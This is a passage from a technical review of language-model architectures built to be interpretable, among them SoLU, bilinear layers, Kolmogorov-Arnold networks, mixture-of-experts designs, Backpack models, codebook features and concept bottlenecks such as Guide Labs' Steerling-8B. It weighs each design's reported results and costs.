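SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after the SoLU, a standard operation that subtracts the average of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, models of 1 to 64 layers performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%. The largest had about 50 billion parameters, which is a realistic scale.

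Three members of the team then rated 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of neurons with SoLU and about 35% without. In the 64-layer models, they found one for 42% with SoLU (25 neurons) and 33% without (20 neurons), a difference that could be due to chance. The team suggests that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

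The layer normalisation also contributed to the gain. A 16-layer model with the normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

The SoLU models gave the team its first clear view of many neurons, especially in early layers. Three early neurons each responded to "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans), and none responded to the English word. A neuron in one model's last layer responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers". In a one-layer model, the team could check such interpretations against the weights, because each neuron changes the score of every next token in proportion to its activation. One neuron seemed to detect base64, a way of encoding data as random-looking letters and digits. Its weights raised the scores of tokens that mix upper and lower case and lowered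 those of common English words.

### Features hidden by layer normalisation

The normalisation that saved SoLU's performance also undermined the case for it. Suppose one feature has neuron 1 to itself and a weaker feature is spread over neurons 3 and 4:

| Feature | Totals | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58 |
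| Spread over two | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.37, 0.37 | -1, -1, 1, 1 |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature's activations are a tenth the size of the other feature's, so somebody looking for strong activations would miss them. But layer normalisation then rescales both lists to a length of 2, so the next matrix receives the two features at equal strength.

For the same reason, the normalisation cancels the division by the sum of the exponentials, so the network would give the same answers with x × exp(x) as its activation function. Large totals still dominate small ones for the same token, but a feature spread over several neurons survives if no stronger feature is present. The raters saw activations from before the normalisation, where such a feature looks negligible.

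Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in real models. One of them examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mostly when the words described parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern. After the normalisation, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The researcher tested only this neuron and did not blind the sorting, but the team thought the effect was too large to be bias. They also took the recovery in performance as evidence for superposition, since the models improved once they could use it again.

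The team still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more features, but it may have made the remaining features harder to find. They later became more pessimistic about their rating method too. A neuron's strong activations can all fit one rule while its weak ones don't, so an activation function that makes strong activations tidier can raise the ratings without making neurons monosemantic. Training against a proxy for "understandable" has the same problem, but here the researchers, rather than the training procedure, selected the design.

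### Bilinear layers

SoLU was meant to make each neuron readable. A bilinear layer makes it possible to analyse a layer's outputs without interpreting its neurons at all. Many recent language models already compute each neuron's activation as the product of two weighted sums, with an activation function on one of the two. A bilinear layer leaves out that function, so the activation is

(w · x) × (v · x)

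where w and v are the neuron's two lists of weights. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits the idea of using such layers for interpretability to a 2023 note by Lee Sharkey. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, with Sharkey among them, developed the analysis and tested it on images and text.

For example, let x₁ measure negation, as in "not", and x₂ measure negative sentiment. A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) outputs x₁x₂, which can also be written as a difference of two squares:

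x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² - ¼(x₁ - x₂)²

| Input | ¼(x₁ + x₂)² | ¼(x₁ - x₂)² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Negative sentiment only (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron is a detector for both features together, and the formula shows this for every possible input.

Larger layers work the same way. Every output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, which mathematicians call a quadratic form. One can write its coefficients as a symmetric matrix Q. In the example, the product x₁x₂ has a coefficient of 1, split equally between the two places where row and column cross:

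Q = [0, ½; ½, 0]

Any such matrix has eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which are directions at right angles to each other, and an eigenvalue λ for each. They turn the output into a sum of squares:

output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + ...

Here the eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71), with eigenvalues of ½ and -½, which gives the two squares above. To analyse an output that depends on many neurons, such as the score for a digit, researchers add up the neurons' matrices, weighting each by its neuron's effect on the score. This works even if the individual neurons are polysemantic, because the analysis uses only the sum. Directions whose eigenvalues are small in magnitude contribute little, so a person can start with the few whose eigenvalues are large in magnitude.

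### What the bilinear weights revealed

Pearce and colleagues first trained a network with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits. Each digit's score had 512 eigenvalues, but only a few were large. Two of the strongest eigenvectors for a 5 detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly detected signs of another digit, such as a curve in the top right corner. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across separate training runs, with cosines between 0.8 and 0.9.

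The eigenvectors also showed a shortcut in networks trained without added noise, which gave weight to pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Using only the weights, without running the network, the team built a pattern that made it misclassify digits when added to those pixels alone. This is strong evidence that the eigenvectors describe the mechanism. Training with noisy images mostly removed the shortcut.

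In another test, the team used a task from a public interpretability challenge, in which a classifier had to answer "true" for images similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. Other researchers had solved the challenge with a combination of methods, access to the data and a hint. In the bilinear version, a single large eigenvector contained the picture, but the team had to train that version themselves because the method does not work on the original classifier.

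For text, they trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. To get outputs with a clear meaning, they used sparse autoencoders, a post hoc method that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. One output feature resembled the worked example. It needed both a negation and a feature that predicted negative words, and it made positive words more likely. It had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (-0.66), and those two terms alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The team chose this example because it was clear, so it doesn't show how many features are this simple.

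They addressed that with two larger models, of 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75. But the result depended heavily on the sparse autoencoder. For one layer of the larger model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's error fell by only about 10%. The apparent simplicity therefore comes from both the bilinear layer and the post hoc features.

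### The cost and limits of bilinear layers

The bilinear model performed slightly worse. On the children's stories, it reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the version with an activation function that many current models use. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 26.3% and 26.7% for the correct next token. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time instead of equal data, the gap almost disappeared (1.337 and 1.336), because the bilinear layer runs slightly faster.

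Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. SwiGLU's activation function is x × sigmoid(βx), which becomes the straight line x/2 when β = 0. They gradually lowered β to zero and continued training, for 400 million tokens in all. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than an unconverted model's after the same extra training. They tried only one schedule, and the gap was still shrinking when they stopped.

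The sum of squares gives the same output for x and -x, so a layer without biases cannot respond to a single feature in proportion to its strength. Biases fix this in principle, but the team found that training often failed to use them well. The eigenvectors also have to be at right angles to each other, while features in superposition do not, so an eigenvector may mix several features.

The exact analysis also covers only one layer. Feeding one bilinear layer into another produces products of four inputs, a third layer produces products of eight, and a transformer has attention layers and normalisations in between. Pearce and colleagues suggest that their approach could eventually support proofs about how large a layer's outputs can become, though such proofs would fall far short of guaranteeing a whole model's behaviour. B-cos networks offer nothing comparable, because each of their weighted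 sums holds for only one input.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) in 2024. In place of a weight, each connection in a KAN applies a curve that training can shape, and each neuron only adds up the results. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks* (2026) gives the formula for two layers:

f(x) = Σⱼ Φⱼ(Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ))

Here φᵢⱼ is the curve on the connection from input i to hidden neuron j, and Φⱼ is the curve from that neuron to the output. Each curve is usually a simple fixed function plus a spline, as *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) describes:

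φ(x) = w_b × b(x) + w_s × Σₖ cₖBₖ(x)

The functions Bₖ are overlapping bumps, each covering a short stretch of the input. Training sets their heights cₖ and the two scaling factors.

Ideally, a person can look at the curves and replace them with formulas. A KAN with two hidden neurons could compute the product x₁x₂ from the bilinear example. The first neuron would add the inputs, and the second would subtract x₂ from x₁. Their curves to the output would be ¼u² and -¼u², where u is the neuron's value. A plot of all six curves would show four straight lines and two parabolas, from which a person could read off the difference of two squares. Finding a formula that fits data is called symbolic regression, and a KAN reduces it to recognising one curve at a time.

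Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem about continuous functions of n inputs, each between 0 and 1. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) states that the theorem guarantees that two layers of curves with 2n + 1 hidden neurons can represent any such function exactly. *RPN* (2024) points out that earlier networks had used the theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the curves will be readable, because a continuous curve can still be too jagged for anyone to recognise.

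*SW-KAN* (2026) repeats the usual claim that KANs are interpretable in a mathematically meaningful sense, not merely explainable afterwards. This is plausible for small networks. The KAN in *Holomorphic Neural ODEs* has two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, so it has only 20 curves to inspect. But replacing a learned curve with a formula is an approximation. A spline that follows a parabola between -2 and 2 may differ from it at 5, and several formulas may fit the spline about equally well over that range.

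*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) gives an idea of how much a person would have to read. The method removes unneeded connections and builds the rest partly from simple formulas. These are typical counts over several runs:

| Data | Inputs | Connections | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | 25 | 16 |
| Airfoil | 5 | 30 | 26 |
| Concrete | 13 | 448 | 61 |

Removing 86% of the connections for concrete is impressive, but the remaining expression has 61 curves, too many for anyone to understand at a glance.

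Language models are far larger. A neuron layer that takes 512 numbers to 2,048 neurons and back has 2.1 million connections, so a KAN version would have 2.1 million curves. With eight bumps per curve, it would need about 17 million numbers instead of 2.1 million. The curves would also be hard to interpret. In physics, x₁ may be a temperature, so a reader can understand a curve over it, but a single number in a token's list usually has no such meaning. Barez and colleagues include KANs in their survey of methods for building interpretability into models, but KANs remain unproven as a replacement for the neuron layers of large language models.

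### Monet

A mixture of experts splits a layer of neurons into smaller layers, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer uses only the few with the highest scores. Designers adopted mixtures mainly to save computation, but mixtures could also reduce superposition, because features that never go to the same expert don't have to share neurons. With only about eight experts per layer, though, each expert still has to handle many unrelated subjects.

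*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) increases the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory, so it builds each one from two parts. There are 512 first parts and 512 second parts, which can be paired in 512 × 512 = 262,144 ways. In one version, the first part computes the expert's neurons and the second turns them into an output. In the other, each part supplies half of the neurons and half of the output.

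The second version lost little accuracy. On eight standard benchmarks, it averaged 0.6 to 1 point less than ordinary models trained on the same amount of text, at three sizes up to 4.1 billion parameters. When the questions came with five worked examples, the gap was 0.7 to 1.7 points. The ordinary models were slightly smaller.

To test whether Monet's experts specialise, Park and colleagues deleted the experts that the router used at least twice as much for one subject as for any other. On a 14-subject test, accuracy in the targeted subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points (2.7 on average) and changed much less in most other subjects. These drops are modest, but models of this size answered only about 35% of the questions correctly to begin with, and guessing would give 25%. An ordinary model lost accuracy across more subjects when the team removed its specialised neurons, but the comparison is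 uneven because they removed about 6% of its neurons per subject and only 2.2% of Monet's experts.

Results for computer code were much clearer. The measure was the share of programming problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. Deleting the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 points for Python and by 1.1 points on average for five other languages. Deleting the experts for each of the other languages lowered that language's share by 9.1 to 26.6 points. Deletion was less effective against toxic text. On prompts that tend to provoke it, removing 4.1% of the experts lowered the probability of a toxic output from 93% to 77% without affecting benchmark scores. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56% and reduced accuracy by about a point.

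Deleting a group of experts shows that the group matters for a subject, but not that each expert has one meaning. Park and colleagues also published examples for single experts. One responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and they describe another as responding to "Bay" as a place. But seven of the ten examples for the second expert are the word "Water" in the names of water authorities, including El Paso's. Its meaning may be closer to "regional bodies", or it may have more than one meaning.

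### MoE-X and a comparison on chess

Researchers tested these designs in different ways, so it is hard to say which works best. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, compared several on the same task. They trained eight-layer transformers to continue chess games written as text. The moves determine where every piece stands, so they could check whether neurons track facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on a particular square.

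Each fact's score is the F1 score of the neuron that predicts it best. An F1 score of 1 means the neuron is active exactly when the fact is true. Coverage is the average of these scores over all facts. A second score, reconstruction, measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

Their own design, MoE-X, has eight experts, of which two are active for each token. It differs from a standard mixture in two ways. The experts use ReLUs, so that many activations are exactly zero, and the router prefers experts that will have few active neurons. It estimates this without running them:

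expected number of active neurons = D × Φ(μ/σ)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated average and spread of their totals for this token, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. An expert with 2,048 neurons would have about 325 active neurons at μ/σ = -1 and 1,024 at μ/σ = 0, so the router chooses an expert at -1 over one at 0.

| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
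|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| GEGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet both did worse than the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts cannot function independently because its routing makes their scores depend on one another, and they call for a re-evaluation of the field. SoLU's result fits its designers' later doubts, since coverage depends on more than a neuron's strongest activations. The table provides little evidence about bilinear layers, because GEGLU, unlike a bilinear layer, keeps an activation function on one of its two sums, and because a bilinear layer does not need readable neurons.

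The mixtures had an advantage in this comparison because their layers were wider. Yang and colleagues gave all models the same number of active parameters, so the ordinary model had 4,096 neurons in the layer while the standard mixture and MoE-X had 16,384. Coverage uses the best neuron for each fact, so the mixtures had four times as many candidates. The team's experiments with ordinary models showed that widening the layer raises coverage. Much of the benefit may therefore come from width, which a mixture provides without increasing the number of active parameters.

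In separate tests of MoE-X's two changes, the ReLUs raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and the new router added only another 0.011. Coverage hardly changed.

On ordinary text, MoE-X predicted the next token better than GPT-2, an older language model, but it used about 50% more active parameters. To test how interpretable its neurons were, the team had a language model describe each neuron from passages that activated it, then use the description to pick out other passages that activated it. The small MoE-X matched GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder on this test, and the medium one did better. MoE-X does not need an autoencoder, which made GPT-2's predictions considerably worse.

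Later evidence suggests that mixture-of-experts models may be easier to interpret even when they aren't designed to be. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well single neurons identify chosen concepts in twelve language models. A single neuron in an expert often identified a concept nearly as well as a group of neurons did, while ordinary models needed several neurons for the same concept. The effect was clearer in models that use a smaller share of their experts at once. These neurons could still respond to concepts that nobody tested, but the result matters because large models can get this benefit from a design that also saves computation.

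All of these changes apply to the neuron layers and don't alter the lists of numbers that represent each token between those layers. Elhage and colleagues expected even more superposition in those lists, because no activation function acts on their individual numbers.

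## Readable embeddings in language models, 2023 to 2026

Other researchers have tried to use parts that people can read to build token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) or the vectors that layers add to them. These parts can be fixed vectors for each word, entries from a learned list, or named concepts. The company Guide Labs has used named concepts in a model with 8 billion parameters.

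### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, called sense vectors. To predict the next word, a Backpack adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ × C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of word j, and αₗⱼ is its non-negative weight, which depends on the whole text. A linear layer then turns o into a score for every possible next word. Like a B-cos network, a Backpack computes a sum that depends on its input, but each word's sense vectors are the same in every sentence.

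A person can read a sense vector by listing the words whose scores it raises most. For "science", one sense vector raises the scores of "fiction" and "denial", another those of "replication" and "citation", and another that of "settled". These senses don't match dictionary definitions, and nobody labelled them. Senses with the same number often have similar effects across different words. Sense 14 of "build" raises the score of "bridges", and sense 14 of "appreciate" raises that of "nuance", both of which can be objects of the verb. This may be because one small network computes all the sense vectors from the words' embeddings.

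Changing a sense vector has an effect that one can calculate. Suppose sense 10 of "nurse" scores "she" 3 points above "he", and everything else in the sentence scores the two words equally. "She" is then exp(3 × weight) times as likely as "he":

| Weight on sense 10 | Original vector | Vector halved | Vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.48 | 2.12 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 1 |

The effect has the same direction in every sentence because the weights can't be negative, though its size varies. Editing the vector doesn't change the weights, since a separate transformer computes them from the words. In an ordinary transformer, a word's vector passes through every later layer, so the same edit could have quite different effects in different sentences.

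Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession words favoured the stereotypical pronoun. They tested this with short prompts such as "My CEO said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun ("he" or "she") by that of the other. They used the average of these ratios as the measure of bias, so an unbiased model would score 1.

| Model | Bias ratio |
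|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.02 |
| Transformer, gender direction removed from the profession's embedding | 6.72 |
| Backpack | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, best fraction of sense 10 removed for each profession | 2.16 |

Removing sense 10 eliminated 44% of the excess over 1, and tuning the fraction for each profession eliminated 65%. The remaining bias must come from other senses or other words. Hewitt and colleagues could not explain why the Backpack was less biased to begin with. Each prompt contained one profession and called for a pronoun next, so the result is weak evidence about bias in longer texts.

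In another test, the researchers replaced the direction for "Apple" in the sense vectors of "MacBook" with the direction for "HP". The model then continued a sentence about the MacBook by discussing HP's computing strategy. They present this only as an illustration, with a few samples and no success rate.

They compared performance using perplexity, which is one divided by the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a probability of 5%, and lower perplexity is better.

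| Test | Backpack, 170 million parameters | Transformer, 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Accuracy on words that depend on distant context | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| Accuracy on English grammar | 76.3% | 81.9% |

The Backpack contains a transformer the same size as the one it is compared with, plus 46 million parameters for the sense vectors. It therefore needs 37% more parameters to perform about as well, and it took longer to train. It also needs several senses per word. In shorter runs of a smaller Backpack, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

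Hewitt and colleagues deny that Backpacks are inherently interpretable, and doubt that any architecture is. As in B-cos networks, the sum does not show why its weights have the values they do, and in a Backpack those weights come from an opaque transformer. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a Backpack could handle negation by recognising "not" and shifting the weights. If so, the step that most needs explaining would happen inside the transformer.

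The original Backpack researchers trained models of up to 170 million parameters and didn't know whether the design would scale. They also expected trouble with word fragments, which have no clear meaning by themselves. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the same formula to Chinese, with characters as the units.

### Codebook features

A Backpack's readable vectors appear only at its output. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) puts readable vectors inside the network by restricting what its layers can add to each token's list of numbers. Each restricted part of a layer has a codebook, a large set of learned vectors called codes. The network compares the part's output with every code by cosine similarity, then replaces the output with the sum of the k most similar codes.

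For example, take an output of (3, 1), a codebook of four codes, and k = 2:

| Code | Cosine with (3, 1) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.95 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 0.89 | Yes |
| (0, 2) | 0.32 | No |
| (-1, 1) | -0.45 | No |

The chosen codes sum to (3, 1), so this output passes through unchanged. But an output of (3.3, 0.8) selects the same two codes and also becomes (3, 1), so later layers can't distinguish the two outputs. Softmax linear units still let weak activations carry information, which a codebook prevents because each code is either on or off. With k = 1 and 10,000 codes, a codebook passes on only about 13 bits per token, while a list of 128 numbers with 4 bits each could pass on 512.

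Tamkin and colleagues add the codebooks to a trained model and continue training it. Choosing codes isn't differentiable, so they treat the choice as fixed and update only the chosen codes. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the codes would grow without a second loss term that keeps them close to the outputs they replace.

Their first test used an artificial language with a known structure. A machine moves at random among 100 numbered states, each with ten possible successors, and the model reads the state numbers digit by digit. With codebooks on both the attention heads and the neuron layers, performance depended heavily on k. The table shows how often the model's continuations followed the machine's rules.

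| Codes chosen at a time | Valid transitions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% |
| 4 | 76.3% |
| 16 | 91.5% |
| 128 | 95.8% |
| No codebook | 96.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the model with k = 1, the easiest to read and the least accurate. Its neuron layers output only 128 numbers per token, yet they had codes for individual states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit, such as the 0 of state 40. When a state's code was active, it was right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron at the same recall. When the team replaced the active codes in the neuron layers with those of another state, the model's predictions moved almost entirely to that state's successors. Replacing them in only one layer had much less effect, so the layers evidently store copies of the same information.

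They then added codebooks to two language models, one trained on children's stories and one on Wikipedia. The models they analysed had codebooks (k = 8) only on the attention heads, which left the neuron layers unrestricted. On the stories, next-token accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9%. On Wikipedia, the accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million. Raising k to 64 recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but a sum of 64 codes is harder to read than a sum of eight.

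Some codes were active on the names of months, on names beginning with B, or in passages about fighting. A fighting code could be active on "the" but not on the next word, "quarrel", perhaps because the model stores information in neighbouring tokens. On simple text patterns, the codes were on average over 30% more precise than neurons, but the team had picked codes that already looked interpretable, so typical codes may be less precise.

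To test whether codes could control the model's output, they looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage and seemed to represent its topic. They then switched these codes on while the model generated text, replacing either one or all eight of the codes in an attention head.

| Topic | Mentioned normally | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
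| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes clearly influence the topic. The model often introduced the topic several words later, where it fitted the text, which suggests that the codes represent more than a preference for certain words. But the score only counts texts that contain words related to the topic, and topics are easy to steer. Tamkin and colleagues left style, sentiment and logic for later work. People also have to work out what each code means from examples, as with the prototypes in image classifiers.

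### Concept bottlenecks for text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) avoided that step by naming the units in advance, as Koh and colleagues had done for images. Their text classifiers have between 208 and 476 concept units, followed by a linear layer with few connections. ChatGPT proposed the concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. Labelling every text by hand or with a language model would have been too expensive, so Sun and colleagues scored each text on each concept by how close their embeddings were. They then corrected the scores by setting a concept's score to zero for every text outside its class.

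| Texts | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction nearly closes the gap in accuracy, but it also makes the concept labels depend on the class the model is supposed to predict. A positive review that complains about the price gets a label of zero for "overpriced", because that concept belongs to the negative class. As with the majority-vote labels for birds, the unit can match its labels by detecting the class instead of the concept.

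People who were shown a concept and the texts that most activated its unit rated the match 4.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach that uses a language model to label texts. The earlier approach was at a disadvantage because Sun and colleagues could afford to label only 1,000 texts per dataset for it.

In another test, switching off the "overpriced" unit changed the classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about the price. This supports the unit's name, though the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to the share of all negative reviews that complain about the price.

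Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts is enough to choose the next word. So Sun and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed units, as Havasi and colleagues did for images, and a final linear layer takes both the concepts and the unnamed units as input. The model might then learn to use only the unnamed units, in which case changing a concept would not affect the output.

To prevent this, they train an extra classifier to guess the concept from the unnamed units, while training the unnamed units to leave it unsure. The unnamed units reduce

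Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept i. With two concepts, this is -0.33 for a confident guess of (0.9, 0.1) and -0.69 for (0.5, 0.5), so training favours the even split. The classifier is linear and can miss information that only a more complicated function would find. That is less of a problem here than it sounds, because the layer that computes the word scores is linear too.

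Sun and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using each dataset's classes as the concepts. To steer the model, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to zero. They used a separate classifier to check whether the generated text belonged to the intended class. The perplexities below, computed with an unmodified Llama 3, measure how natural the text was.

| Texts | Named concepts | Steering without separation | Steering with separation | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, with concepts and separation |
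|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News | 4 | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Without the separation, steering towards a chosen kind of film review worked only slightly more often than chance. The concept units identified the class of a text with an accuracy within a point of that of an ordinary model trained for the task. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity unimportant, since garbled text scores around 500, but the perplexity of the Yelp reviews nearly doubled.

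They also built a chatbot with two units that detect whether a request is harmless or harmful and two that steer its answer. It recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and steering worked 91% of the time. None of these models has more than 14 named concepts, however, so the unnamed units must determine most word choices. For example, a "sport" unit can explain why an article is about sport without explaining why the next word is "goal".

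### Guide Labs' Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has tried to name far more of a model's parts. In February 2026, it announced the release of Steerling-8B, a model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in detail in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, so the results below are company claims.

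Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and generates text in blocks. Between its transformer and its final layer is a concept module that splits each token's list of numbers, h, into three parts:

h = named + unnamed + residual

The named part is a sum of learned vectors, one for each of more than 33,000 concepts, with each vector multiplied by the probability that its concept is present. The unnamed part works the same way, but with a larger set of concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual is whatever the other two parts don't capture. Because the final layer is linear, every token's score is the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

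Madsen and colleagues rightly call this sum exact, but the residual makes it exact whatever the concepts are. What matters is how much of a prediction comes from the named part. Their main measure of this is

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score. Two very different predictions can get the same value:

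| Named | Unnamed | Residual | Concept contribution | Named share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 90% | 10% |

Training also raises concept contribution in a way that doesn't require named concepts. One loss term trains the unnamed part to equal h minus the correct named part, so the unnamed concepts can absorb anything the named ones don't cover. Madsen and colleagues report that concept contribution rises as models grow, which means the residual shrinks, but concepts a person could read don't necessarily play a larger role. Anyone who can run the model could calculate the named concepts' share directly from the same sum.

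Other parts of the training help keep the names accurate. At first the model uses the correct concept labels, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. This limits leakage, but less so later, when the model relies more on its own predictions. Another loss term discourages linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still possible. For example, a "sports" unit could also encode gender.

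The names come from Atlas, an automated system in which language models tag text and group the tags into concepts. To check the names, the team showed people words unusually common in texts with a given concept. Across 100 concepts, people found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. In a blind test with 34 concepts, they rated the Atlas names 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. These results are good evidence that the names describe the labelled texts, but they don't test whether Steerling's own units match the names. The team checked this by having a language model compare each name with the tokens that the concept's vector favours.

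### The cost of named concepts

Guide Labs' most important claim is that the performance penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. The team trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The company's summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a small, constant gap in loss. In the fitted curves, however, the loss of the models with concepts fell faster as computing power increased. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed size of the concept list, which handicaps the smallest models. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the small models are a poor guide to the gap at larger sizes.

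For Steerling-8B itself, the company compares benchmark scores with those of other developers' models.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without the two maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

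Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B beats models trained with comparable compute. Its average across all the tests is higher than those of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of the maths tests, and its training included an extra stage with more maths and code. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored 10 points higher with about twice the compute. These models differ in their data as well as their design, so the table doesn't show how much the concept module alone lowers the scores.

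### Clarity

In June 2026 the company opened Clarity, a chatbot based on Steerling-8B, to invited users. Users can click on part of an answer to see which concepts contributed most to it and which training texts are most similar to it (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). The similar texts did not necessarily cause the answer, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that they did. The company had not yet released a planned feature that shows which words of the prompt mattered.

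Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept. Steerling adds the concept's vector to the token lists in earlier layers, so the effect also depends on the opaque layers that follow. In a Backpack, the effect of changing a sense vector on the scores follows directly from the sum. Suppression in Steerling needs a further step that lowers the scores of words the concept favours. Subtracting the concept's contribution would also raise the scores of words it disfavours. With a concept for academic publishing, subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

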